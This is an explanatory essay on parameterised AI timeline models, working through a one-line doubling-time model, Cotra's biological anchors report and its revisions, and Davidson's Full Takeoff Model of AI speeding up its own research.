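# Parameterised models of AI timelines: why they are built, how they help people who disagree, and which evidence to track

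## What a parameterised timeline model is and what it is for

A parameterised timeline model forecasts when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a defined capability. Its builder writes down what drives AI progress and how those drivers fit together, puts a number on each, and calculates a date. Anyone can inspect the assumptions, so a reader who thinks a number is wrong can change it and see how far the date moves.

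Most published forecasts do not work like that. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, thirteen years sooner than in a similar 2022 survey. On Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely AI that does most economically valuable work as well as people do) moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, collects these figures. (Language models drafted most of the report's text, and researchers checked and revised it.) A date from a survey does not include the reasoning behind it. If one researcher answers 2035 and another 2060, nobody can tell from the answers whether they expect different rates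 of progress or have different machines in mind.

### The parts of a model

An old forecast about chess has all the parts in simple form. In the first edition of their AI textbook, in 1995, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line up to the level of the human champion, Garry Kasparov. The lines crossed in 1997, which turned out to be right. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, treat this as an exception among early AI forecasts, most of which did badly. (It was also a forecast only two years out, with thirty years of data behind it.)

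The *milestone* is the outcome Russell and Norvig were forecasting, a program stronger than the champion. The *indicator* is the rating of the best program, a quantity that people can observe before the milestone is reached and whose value should change the forecast. The yearly gain in rating points and the champion's rating are *parameters*, numbers that a user can change. The straight line is a *structural assumption*, a choice about how the parts fit together. A user can make the line steeper by changing a parameter, but has to build a different model to get a curve.

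AI in general has no equivalent of the chess rating, so forecasters use substitutes. One is *effective compute*, which counts both the amount of calculation used to train a model (its compute) and improvements in algorithms. According to figures that Sarma and colleagues cite, the compute used to train leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Algorithms also improve, so the same amount of calculation produces more ability each year. If a new method gets last year's result from half the calculation, a training run of unchanged size counts as twice as large.

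Another substitute is the *time horizon*, which researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed human experts on a collection of tasks and ran AI models on the same ones, around eight times per task according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. For each model, they then fitted a curve relating its chance of success to the logarithm of the time the humans took. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024.

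The name is easy to misread. One of the main authors, writing for METR (2026), stressed that the horizon is the amount of human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate, not the length of time for which it can work on its own. When the AI succeeds, it is usually much quicker than the human. The same author thinks many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

### One line of arithmetic

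If an indicator grows exponentially, meaning that it doubles in a fixed period, the whole model fits on one line:

time remaining = doubling time × log2(threshold / present value)

The threshold is the value of the indicator at which the forecaster expects the milestone. The base-2 logarithm gives the number of doublings between the indicator's current value and the threshold, and multiplying that number by the doubling time gives the expected time until the milestone.

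Three hypothetical forecasters, A, B and C, use made-up numbers to estimate when AI will take over all the coding at a leading AI company. They agree that the current horizon is 1 hour. A expects it to double every 4 months and thinks the milestone needs a horizon of 1,000 hours, about half a year of full-time work. B agrees on the 1,000 hours but expects the horizon to double every 7 months. C agrees with A on the doubling time but thinks the milestone needs 10,000 hours, about five years of work.

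| Invented forecaster | Doubling time | Threshold | Doublings needed | Months to milestone | Predicted horizon after 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 months | 1,000 hours | 10.0 | about 40 | 2.8 hours |
| B | 7 months | 1,000 hours | 10.0 | about 70 | 1.8 hours |
| C | 4 months | 10,000 hours | 13.3 | about 53 | 2.8 hours |

After six months, one measurement of the horizon helps to separate A from B. Until month 40, no measurement of the horizon can separate A from C, because they follow the same curve and differ only in where the milestone falls on it. In month 40 the horizon reaches 1,000 hours, and we can check whether the coders have become redundant.

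Even for A and B, a measurement at six months would help but might not settle the disagreement, because their predictions differ by a factor of only 1.6 and a noisy measurement could easily land between them. That factor doubles about every nine months, so a later measurement would distinguish their views better.

The parameters also affect the date differently. The time until the threshold is reached is proportional to the doubling time, while a tenfold increase in the threshold adds 3.3 doublings, which is 13 months at A's pace and 23 at B's. People can therefore be very unsure about the threshold and still get a usable range of dates from the formula.

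Modellers handle that range with *Monte Carlo simulation*. They give each parameter a probability distribution, draw one number at random from each, run the model, and repeat this thousands of times. Suppose that every doubling time between 4 and 7 months is equally likely, and so is every threshold between 1,000 and 10,000 hours on a logarithmic scale. The results then range from 40 to 93 months, with half of them below about 63.5. This spread is only as good as the chosen distributions, and it covers only uncertainty about the parameter values, because every run assumes that the doubling time stays constant throughout.

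Serious models have many more parts than this. They may include a slowdown in compute growth as chips or money run short, or, like the AI Futures Model, the effect of AI speeding up the research that produces the next AI. But most still have a quantity that grows and a level it has to reach.

### Why modellers go to the trouble

Modellers admit that many of their inputs are guesses, but they argue that anyone who names a date is also assuming, however vaguely, some rate of progress and some finishing line. Modellers have to state these assumptions, so other people can examine and debate them. Sarma and colleagues list this among the strengths of models built on compute.

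A model also does calculations that nobody does well by intuition. A forecaster may have sensible opinions about chip supply, investment, better algorithms and how much AI already speeds up its own development, but still find it hard to consider them all at once and arrive at a year. A model at least combines them the same way each time.

The model also helps people find out which arguments are worth having. If A debates whether the threshold is 1,000 or 2,000 hours, the answer would move the date by exactly one doubling, or 4 months. The disagreement with B over doubling times accounts for a 30-month difference.

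A parameterised model also makes it easier to update a forecast with new data. When the six-month measurement comes in, A and B know which of their numbers it affects and can quickly rerun the calculation, whereas someone who arrived at a date by intuition has to rely on intuition again to revise it.

A parameterised model can still be wrong. Sarma and colleagues point out that modest changes to uncertain inputs can shift the forecast of one of the most influential compute-based models by decades, and that nobody has systematically replicated that model. To allow for this, many modellers also publish an *all-things-considered forecast*, their final view after adjusting for whatever they think the model leaves out. This is sensible, but it brings back some of the private judgement that the model was supposed to expose, so they need to explain the adjustment too.

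### What coordination could mean

People who disagree about AI timelines may still have to act together, for example by funding the same research, writing the same rules or sitting on the same board. Whether a shared model helps them depends on what they use it for. It might let them trace a disagreement to a specific parameter, agree beforehand what evidence would change each side's view, or settle on a plan that depends on events without agreeing on a date.

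The one-line model is best at tracing disagreements about dates to disagreements about parameters. The 30 months between A and B come entirely from the doubling time, and the 13 months between A and C come entirely from the threshold. B's and C's dates are closer together than A's and B's, but B and C disagree about both parameters, and the two disagreements partly cancel. Someone with B's 7-month doubling time and a threshold of 200 hours would name almost the same month as C, so the two would appear to agree in a survey of dates even though they agree only about the present.

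In the written dialogue *AI Timelines*, the forecasters Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil spent three hours looking for the sources of their differences in this way. Cotra and Kokotajlo both used models centred on compute. The first half of the conversation dealt with the differences between the two of them, and the second half with their differences from Erdil.

However, tracing a disagreement to a parameter, such as the threshold, doesn't explain why one person chose 1,000 hours and another 10,000. *We need Git for AI Timelines*, a 2026 essay, complains that when forecasters revise a parameter, readers often can't find out why. It proposes that each forecaster keep a public file, using an agreed definition of the milestone, with a dated explanation for every change. (Git is software that programmers use to keep such records of their code.)

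Agreeing on evidence in advance works for A and B. They can write down today that B will shorten their forecast if the horizon is near 2.8 hours in six months, that A will lengthen theirs if it is near 1.8, and that a result halfway between won't settle the disagreement. This doesn't work for A and C if they track only the horizon, because they also need evidence of how useful AI with a given horizon is in practice. If A is right that 1,000 hours is enough, then AI with a horizon of 100 hours should probably be doing more of the company's coding than C would expect. The one-line model has no parameter for how much more, so to make progress they would have to add one and argue about its value.

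A conditional plan requires less agreement. Suppose that all three want outside inspectors in place before the milestone, and that preparing for this takes 18 months. They will never agree on a starting date, but they could agree to start when the measured horizon passes 16 hours. A and C expect that in month 16 and B in month 28. A then expects another 24 months to the milestone, C another 37 and B another 42, so all three expect 18 months of preparation to finish in time. If the preparation took 30 months, A would expect it to finish too late, and they would be arguing about dates again. The three still have to agree on the shortest warning they are willing to plan for.

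Sarma and colleagues recommend a similar approach to governments. They say governments should take the measures that are useful whatever the date, such as building the expertise to evaluate AI systems. Measures that depend on the date need explicit triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself, or the automation of more than half of AI research. They do not recommend that these triggers change policy automatically. They observe that AI has already passed professional examinations and other marks that would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier, and that no single one of these changed policy dramatically. This is a reason to doubt thresholds that nobody had promised to act on, but it applies less to A, B and C, who would have made that promise beforehand, though they could still break it.

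People sometimes coordinate on the forecast itself. For example, the Semiconductor Industry Association's official technology roadmap incorporated Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip grows along a regular curve. Sarma and colleagues consider this useful, and think shared AI timelines could likewise help people coordinate safety research and regulation. They also see a danger in such coordination, because forecasters and AI companies move in the same social circles and may all be wrong together.

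This works fairly smoothly because A, B and C use the same formula and mean the same thing by the milestone. Disagreement over the model's structure is harder to resolve. An invented fourth person, D, also starts at 1 hour with a 4-month doubling time, but thinks each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. D's horizon reaches 1,000 hours in month 26 and is infinite by month 40, when A's reaches 1,000 hours. No value of A's doubling time reproduces D's curve, so they cannot trace their disagreement to a parameter in A's formula. Early evidence barely helps either, since after six months D expects 2.9 hours and A expects 2.8. They could rebuild the model with the 10% as a parameter, which A would set to zero, and modellers often do this. But somebody has to think of the alternative structure first, so an assumption that everyone shares without noticing won't be made a parameter.

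Disagreement over definitions is even harder to resolve, because no measurement can settle it. The survey that produced the 2047 date for machines that outperform people at every task also asked about the full automation of labour, and the median answer was 2116. Two people who each had a different one of these milestones in mind could agree on every fact about AI progress and still give dates 69 years apart. Agreeing on definitions would not end the argument, though. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often still reach very different conclusions.

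### Which indicators are worth watching

Researchers were asking which indicators to track before most of these models were built. In 2020 Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked experts which questions about forecasting AI should take priority. Fifteen of the 32 experts they approached took part, and twelve of those scored the resulting list from 1 to 5. "What are the most useful indicators?" scored 4.1 for importance and 3.89 for feasibility, while the question of how to judge the quality of a metric's signal scored 4.2 and 3.44. The averages across all questions were 3.83 and 3.35. The experts therefore rated both questions above average in importance and thought it would be harder to judge a metric's signal than to identify useful indicators, though only eight or nine people scored each question.

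According to the agenda built on those answers, extending a trend is easy, but it is hard to find a quantity that has enough data and also bears on something decision makers care about. For instance, the error that language models are trained to minimise falls smoothly as compute grows, so it is easy to extrapolate, but nobody understands well what a given value implies for the tasks a model will be able to do. Scores on the tasks themselves are more meaningful, but they often move in jumps, which makes them harder to extrapolate.

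An indicator is useful for settling a disagreement only if people on each side expect different values for it, it changes early, people can measure it reliably, and those who need it can see it.

The time horizon meets the first requirement for A and B but not for A and C. This is easy to overlook because an indicator can be closely tied to AI progress and worth tracking for other reasons, yet still be useless for the argument at hand.

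An indicator moves early if it changes while there is still time to act. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for how far AI has taken over AI research. It classes capability tests as leading indicators, since a system has to be able to do the work before a company can hand it over. Some other measures are inherently late. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) discusses a proposal to count the defects in AI-assisted work and measure how long people take to find them, which its proposers concede are lagging indicators. By the time the defects turn up, people have already stopped checking the work closely enough to catch them.

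METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carries a notice that horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A forecasts that the horizon will reach 16 hours in month 16, with two years and six doublings still to go. The limit is a bigger problem for comparing A and D. D forecasts a 16-hour horizon in month 14, when A expects about 11 hours, so the measurement becomes unreliable just as their curves begin to separate. The conditional plan above used 16 hours as its trigger because nobody could have said with confidence when a 100-hour trigger had been met.

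Visibility tends to work against the other three. Sarma and colleagues note that the most direct data on whether AI is speeding up AI research, such as internal productivity figures and records of code changes, belongs to the companies. Outsiders mostly have public benchmarks, and Chan and colleagues doubt that these reflect how much work AI has taken over. They propose combining several imperfect metrics and giving the sensitive ones only to auditors or governments. That could be enough for a regulator's plan, but it would not help two outside forecasters check which of them was right. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published some figures of this kind, including measures of staff productivity and of how AI contributes to their research. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, neither company has proposed a value at which those figures would trigger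 limits.

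## Biological anchors, 2020: replacing estimates as evidence arrives

Open Philanthropy is a foundation that funds work on AI risks, among other causes. According to *Biological Anchors* (2022), a review by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, the foundation had about $20 billion when it asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra posted her report, usually called "bio anchors", in September 2020. In the announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that many inputs were "very much in flux" and attached a model that readers could adjust.

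Her milestone was *transformative AI*, meaning AI that makes the economy grow about ten times faster, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. She told Daniel Filan in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, that the foundation most needed to know whether there was a good case that the chance of this happening within 10 to 20 years was in the tens of percent. Her colleague Holden Karnofsky had written in 2016 that the chance was at least 10% within 20 years, which is why the year 2036 recurs in the forecasts.

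If the case held up, the foundation would move money to AI from other causes. It could also fund more specific work, since it would probably already know which companies and kinds of system mattered. If transformative AI was at least 30 years away, Cotra would have favoured slower projects, such as working with high-school students, because the people who would build it might not yet have been born.

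### From a brain to a year

Earlier forecasters, including Ray Kurzweil, expected human-level AI once a computer as powerful as a brain became cheap, and mostly named dates between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought they had left out most of the cost. Such a computer also needs the right program, and developers find that program by training, which takes far more calculation than running the result. She therefore estimated the cost of training.

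Her starting point was an estimate by another colleague, Joe Carlsmith, that the brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP per second. (A FLOP is one basic arithmetic operation.) He assumed that each synapse fires about once a second and does 1 to 10 operations when it fires. Engineers' designs are usually less efficient than evolution's, as cameras are compared with eyes, so Cotra guessed that a transformative model built with 2020 methods would have to be ten times larger, at 10^16 FLOP per second. To get the training cost, she multiplied:

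training compute = FLOP per second × seconds per data point × number of data points

The middle term is the *effective horizon length*, the time a model acts before it gets feedback on how well it did. A language model predicting the next word gets feedback in about a second, while evolution selects animals by whether they reproduce, which takes years. This differs from METR's time horizon. According to Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) and a reader's comment under it, the horizon in the report's shortest-horizon version averaged about 32 seconds, and the median model needed about 22 trillion data points. Multiplying the terms gives 10^16 × 32 × 2.2×10^13, or about 7×10^30 FLOP. With a year per data point, the total would be about 7×10^36 FLOP.

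Three of the six anchors use short, medium and long horizons and range from roughly 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP. The lifetime anchor counts only the computation one brain does while growing up, at 10^15 FLOP per second for 30 years, or about 10^24 FLOP. The evolution anchor counts the computation done by every nervous system among our ancestors since the first neurons. The genome anchor falls between those two and assumes a model with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes. For comparison, GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train.

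Cotra turned each anchor into a probability distribution and gave it a weight. The weights added up to 90%, and the remaining 10% covered the possibility that every anchor was far too low, as Epoch AI explains in a summary. The combined distribution spanned about 22 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

She then forecast how much training a developer could afford. In symbols, the probability that the training is affordable by year t is

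P(t) = Σ wᵢ × Fᵢ( S(t) × H(t) × Aᵢ(t) )

S is how many dollars someone would spend on one training run, H is how many FLOP a dollar buys, and Aᵢ is the factor by which better algorithms have cut the compute requirement since 2020. Their product is effective compute. Fᵢ is the probability that this much effective compute is enough if anchor i is right, and wᵢ is the anchor's weight.

Cotra assumed that spending would reach about 1% of GDP by 2050, roughly $1 trillion. A dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and she assumed this would double every 2.5 years, which gives 12 doublings by 2050, or a factor of about 4,100. She also assumed that algorithms would improve at about the same pace, for another factor of 4,100 (a slight simplification, because she varied this rate between anchors). Multiplying 10^12 dollars by 4.1×10^20 FLOP per dollar by 4,100 gives about 1.7×10^36 FLOP. That is well above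 what the lifetime and short-horizon anchors require, but below the top of the long-horizon range. Adding up the weighted probabilities gives a little under 50% for 2050. The model reached 50% in 2053, which Cotra rounded to 2050, and about 80% in 2100.

Affordable training is only a proxy for the milestone. Cotra noted that several specialised systems might transform the economy before anyone could afford to train one general model, and that a shortage of training data could delay the transformation.

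### Where people disagreed

Cotra changed the inputs live during the interview with Filan. The model gave about a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2036. This rose to 25% if spending doubled every year instead of every 2.5 years, and fell to 12% with no algorithmic progress. Giving every anchor equal weight hardly moved the median but greatly changed the chance of transformative AI within 5 or 10 years, the period the foundation cared about most.

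Nearly all the criticism Cotra received was about the weights she gave the anchors. Some people thought the lifetime anchor's estimate of training computation would be enough, while others thought training would take nearly as much as the evolution anchor. She had also given less probability to every estimate that implied training was already cheap, because if it cost a million dollars, somebody would surely have done it. People with short timelines complained that this came close to ruling out their view in advance. She partly agreed, and thought that dropping this assumption and expecting sudden progress would move the dates at least five years earlier, and perhaps ten.

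A reader who reviewed *Draft report on AI timelines* wanted every discussion of timelines to begin from Cotra's framework. He argued that someone who thought data was the real bottleneck could still use it by entering a trend for data collection. Marius Hobbhahn, another AI safety researcher, modified Cotra's code for *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022). He entered his own estimates and got a median of 2036, 14 years earlier than hers. Anyone could compare their inputs to see what caused the difference.

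### The 2022 revision

Cotra published new probabilities in August 2022.

| | 2020 report | 2022 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| Chance by 2050 | 50% | 60% |
| Median year | about 2050 | about 2040 |

(The 15% is her own later statement of the report's result, a little below what the spreadsheet showed in the interview.)

The first change she listed was to the milestone. She had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, but now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because the faster research would soon produce the rest. The new milestone required a smaller model and a shorter horizon. She had also favoured long horizons because she expected a transformative model to need to learn new skills efficiently, but she no longer thought the first ones would need to. She now gave explicit weight to a horizon of about one second,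 like that of an ordinary language model.

Her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 had been nearly ten times too low, an error equal to about eight years of hardware progress at her assumed rate. She also thought that spending and research would probably speed up as AI became profitable and began to help with the research, whereas the report had extended past trends. Larger models had also kept improving, and some benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters expected.

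Only some of the revisions came from new evidence. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten later quoted Cotra as saying that they were mostly the result of thinking and talking to people. She didn't announce a new figure for the rate of algorithmic progress. One of the first questions under *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* was whether she still assumed that efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, since more recent data suggested it doubled every year.

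The foundation's plans hardly changed either. In theory the new dates justified moving more money to AI, but the foundation already wanted to spend more on AI than its staff could find good grants for. Karnofsky's threshold had been a 10% chance by 2036, and both 15% and 35% exceed it.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of advanced AI for two decades, attacked the whole approach in 2021. In his view, the brain's rate of calculation carries no information about when AGI will arrive, because it describes a design that evolution found, and the computation an artificial design needs depends on methods that nobody has invented yet. He also expected those methods to break with existing ones, which a smooth curve of algorithmic progress would miss. In a dialogue from Alexander's 2022 review, Yudkowsky's character predicts that two years before the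 end of the world, somebody will publish another biological estimate putting AGI 30 years away.

Cotra's report already answered part of this, since the forecasts that had failed by then estimated only the computation needed to run a brain, while hers estimated the computation needed to find the program. In the dialogue, the foundation's side adds that her method would have pointed to around 2050 in earlier years too. That shows the method is stable, but not that it is right. Cotra had told Filan that the argument was "kind of timeless", because someone could have made most of it in the 1950s or 1960s, and she counted this as both a strength and a weakness. Karnofsky claimed less for the method. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he used it to find a plausible range of dates.

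The bounding defence is better than it may sound because effective compute grows so quickly. If it grows 3.6-fold a year, an anchor that is wrong by a factor of a million shifts the forecast date by about 11 years. At 10.7-fold a year, the error is under 6 years. But the resulting range is useful only if some amount of compute, used roughly as developers use it now, would be enough to build transformative AI. Cotra assumed an 80% chance that it would be, but comparisons with brains can do little to confirm that number, and I think Yudkowsky was right on this point.

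Epoch AI's Direct Approach bases its compute threshold on trends in language models rather than on biology. As language models train on more compute, their text becomes harder to tell from a person's, and the approach extrapolates this trend to predict how much text an ideal judge would have to read to spot the difference. The user picks a length, such as that of a scientific paper, and the approach estimates the compute needed to pass as human over that length. *Timelines to Transformative AI* discusses this model alongside Cotra's because both assume that scaling up will work, and considers objections to both. The estimate depends heavily on the chosen length. For example, if the remaining difference halved with every hundredfold increase in compute, making the text ten times longer would raise the requirement by nearly seven orders of magnitude.

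### Which estimates failed

Alexander revisited the subject in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), relying on a 2025 report card by John Crox. Crox had checked Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, a 2023 descendant of bio anchors, against data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had come close on spending and the price of compute, though they had ignored that training runs tend to get longer. They greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, which they put at about 30% a year and Epoch AI put at about 200%. Overall, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold.

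Alexander describes the distance to be covered as about twelve orders of magnitude. At constant growth from 2020, that gives a rough idea of how much each error mattered:

| Assumption | Algorithms, per year | Compute, per year | Twelve orders reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 1.3× | 2.8× | 2042 |
| Cotra's main source, unadjusted | 1.7× | 2.8× | 2038 |
| Measured algorithmic progress only | 3.0× | 2.8× | 2033 |
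| Both measured | 3.0× | 3.6× | 2032 |

(The first row comes out earlier than 2053 mainly because Cotra had spending grow more slowly after the first few years.)

Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress was an OpenAI study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 classifier, had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because many researchers had worked directly on that benchmark, and nobody could work directly on transformative AI. Alexander thinks she adjusted in the wrong direction. He argues that efficiency improves slowly on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the gains, and much faster at the frontier. Even the unadjusted rate would have been far too slow. Cotra had acknowledged spending less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of her model.

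Alexander thinks correcting the numbers largely rescues Cotra's model. Crox's corrected run gave 2030, in line with what many forecasters now expect, and no break of the kind Yudkowsky predicted has happened so far. I would give the model somewhat less credit. The corrected run used Davidson's model, which also lets AI speed up its own development, so Cotra's could have given a different date. Agreement with current opinion is also weak confirmation, because transformative AI hasn't arrived and today's forecasters are looking at the same growth figures. The episode does support the assumption that progress would follow measurable trends in effective compute. Yudkowsky has so far been wrong about how progress would come, but his expectation that it would come well before the 2050s looks better than Cotra's median.

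The model also had a structural fault, which Hobbhahn pointed out in 2022. Cotra used random draws only for the amount of compute required, and gave spending, hardware prices and algorithms a single forecast each. The model therefore included no uncertainty about the forecast that turned out most wrong. Alexander estimates that, as a result, it gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's median.

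A commenter on Astral Codex Ten had a less flattering explanation, which was that social pressure had more or less fixed the answer beforehand. If Cotra had used a better figure for algorithms, the commenter argued, she would have changed some other input to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied that only one suitable study existed, so Cotra had little room to choose. The commenter answered that she had found several other ways to shorten the forecast in her 2022 revision, so she could have adjusted other inputs originally. Outsiders can't settle this, but they would have had less reason to suspect social pressure if Cotra had written down in 2020 which measurements would change which inputs.

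### What anyone could have tracked

From 2020 onward, researchers could measure, at least roughly, spending on the largest training runs, the price of compute and the efficiency of algorithms. Even a crude measurement of algorithmic efficiency would have helped, because growth of 1.3-fold a year and growth of 3-fold a year differ by a factor of more than 2 after one year and more than 5 after two. Repeating the OpenAI study with language models could probably have exposed the error by 2022.

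The estimate of horizon length was harder to replace with evidence. When Filan asked what could change her mind within five years, Cotra described a puzzle game whose levels take people an hour and give no feedback until the end. If a model learned it with less compute than an hour-long horizon implied, she would put much more weight on short horizons. She said nobody had studied the effective horizon directly. In 2022 she reported seeing little evidence that such learning took less compute than she had thought, but she moved towards short horizons anyway because she had changed her mind about what a transformative model needed to do.

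Open Philanthropy paid a researcher to collect data on algorithmic progress, but the examples Cotra gave were classic computing problems such as searching and sorting, and the estimate that proved wrong was about training AI. Cotra has said that she didn't follow particular advances in AI closely between 2020 and 2022. Neither she nor the foundation appears to have promised to measure any input again by a set date, or to have said what result would change the forecast or the grants. Crox made his comparison five years after the report, using data that Epoch AI had collected.

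## The Full Takeoff Model and GATE: letting readers set the parameters

Cotra's model assumed that people did all the work of improving AI, however capable it became. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) dropped that assumption. In his Full Takeoff Model, AI takes over part of the research before it can do all of it, and the extra research brings more capable AI sooner. Open Philanthropy published the report, and Epoch AI turned the model into a web page where anyone can enter their own numbers.

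Davidson mainly wanted to know how sudden *takeoff* would be. He measured it from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from automating the tasks and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run AIs in place of all the people doing those tasks. He admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary, but AI at that level could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy.

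Davidson's full text, *Takeoff speeds report*, explains why the length of takeoff matters. A short takeoff gives governments little time to respond to clear evidence of danger, safety researchers little time to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and the leading developer's rivals less time to catch up. Davidson hoped that a view on takeoff would produce predictions about what happens before AGI, so that people could correct the view if those predictions failed.

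### How AI speeds up its own development

The model advances in small steps of time. Each step starts with the effective compute of the largest training run, which is Cotra's product of algorithmic progress (A), FLOP per dollar (H) and spending (S):

E = A × H × S

A curve then converts E into f, the fraction of cognitive tasks that AI can perform. Davidson's best guess was that f reaches 20% at 10^32 FLOP and 100% at 10^36, a figure based on biological anchors. He called the distance between the two FLOP values the *effective FLOP gap*, which here is four orders of magnitude.

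The next equation gives the amount of work that people, AIs and equipment do together in a year. In its simplest form it is

Y = K^α × L^((1−α)(1−f)) × C^((1−α)f)

Y is the work done, L is the number of people, C is the effective compute available for running AIs, and K is the stock of machines and equipment. α is the share of tasks that only equipment can do. Davidson set it at 0 for software research, 0.3 for chip research and 0.5 for the whole economy. C drops out of the equation when f is 0, so people do all the cognitive work, and L drops out when f is 1.

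For software research, AI therefore adds f times C's growth rate to Y's growth rate. Davidson expected C to grow about 100% a year and human investment in software research about 25%. On those numbers, once AI does a quarter of the tasks, it contributes as much growth as rising human investment does.

The full model also makes the tasks poor substitutes for one another, so that whatever is left for people to do holds back the rest. If AI took over a fraction f of the tasks overnight, the work done would rise by a factor between

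1/(1−f) and 1/(1−f)^(1−1/ρ)

where ρ is a negative number describing how well extra output on one task makes up for a shortage on another. Davidson guessed −0.5, which makes the second exponent 3. Automating half the tasks then multiplies output by somewhere between 2 and 8. The factor of 2 comes from people moving to the remaining half, and reaching 8 would take unlimited AIs on the automated half.

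Finally, the model converts research into better algorithms:

A ∝ R^r

R is the total software research done so far, and r is the return to it. Davidson estimated r at 1.25, so doubling R gives 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. He estimated about 5 for chips. Returns still diminish over time, because each doubling of R takes more research than the last. A field with ten years of steady work behind it would need another 7.4 years at the same pace to double software efficiency, and then 12.9 years to double it again.

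AI can reverse that slowdown. Better algorithms raise E, which raises f, and they also let the same chips run more AIs. Both effects increase Y, the year's research, which is added to R and improves the algorithms again. If AIs did all the software research on a fixed stock of chips, with nothing else holding them back, research per year would be proportional to A. Each doubling of A would then take about 13% less time than the one before if r were 1.25, or about 19% more if r were 0.8. The actual model is less explosive because software research also needs chips for experiments, and ten researchers achieve less than ten times as much as one. Davidson still thought it more likely than not that software progress would keep accelerating for a while after AGI.

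Chip research follows the same pattern. Automating the wider economy also raises GDP, and the model assumes that AI spending rises with it.

### From eight years to three

Davidson estimated the length of takeoff in stages. Human investment alone would raise effective compute by about half an order of magnitude a year, so crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude would take about 8 years. Accounting for bottlenecks more carefully raised the estimate to 12 years. Adding the feedback loop, in which AI automates research and production, cut it to 5. He then ran 10,000 simulations with parameters drawn from ranges around his best guesses, and the median fell to about 3 years.

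Davidson's estimate of the gap rests on thin evidence. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than its predecessor's, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size might take AI from 20% of tasks to all of them, which implies a gap of about five orders of magnitude. A comparison of brain size with IQ, which he called a heroic extrapolation, suggested one or two. If the last tasks need training in which feedback comes months apart, and the first 20% don't, the gap is more than five. He settled on four orders of magnitude and thought anything from one to eight plausible.

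He did narrow this down using the fact that AI in 2023 was plainly not doing much of the world's work. He threw out simulations in which AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, and drew new parameters. Simulations with wide gaps often failed this test because they put the first useful automation far below AGI, at a level of compute that developers had already reached. As a result, the median gap fell from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude.

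### What readers can and can't change

On the web page, readers can set the training requirement, the gap, the returns to software and chip research, and the strength of the bottlenecks. They can also set how fast investment grows before and after what Davidson called "wake up", the point at which companies and governments realise how valuable AI could be. He placed this at 6% of tasks. The page plots software, hardware, spending and GDP for the reader's numbers, and includes his reasons for his own choices.

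Other assumptions are built in. The model takes for granted that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 methods. It has no separate input for training data, it lets AI improve only smoothly, and it puts each new AI to work immediately. Davidson allowed for these by adjusting the results by eye:

| Years from 20% to 100% of tasks | Simulations | Davidson's final view |
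|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Median | 2.9 | 3 |
| 90th percentile | 12.5 | 20 |

The median barely moves, but the range widens. The short end gets shorter because AI might improve in a sudden jump, and the long end gets longer because companies take time to adopt AI and collect data. A reader who changes every setting on the page still gets the original, narrower range.

### Which parameters move the forecast

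Davidson varied each parameter from a cautious to an aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The training requirement affected the length of takeoff most, followed by the gap, the penalty for adding researchers who work in parallel, and the returns to software research. The last three parameters on his list concern automation: how much easier AI research is to automate than other work, how badly the remaining human tasks slow research down, and how far AI can make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer.

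The training requirement also moves the date a great deal. Davidson ran the simulations again with its median lowered from about 10^36 FLOP to about 10^31:

| | Median requirement 10^36 | Median requirement 10^31 |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation, 10th percentile | 2029 | 2027 |
| Full automation, median | 2043 | 2033 |
| Full automation, 90th percentile | 2100 or later | 2054 |
| Median length of takeoff | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |

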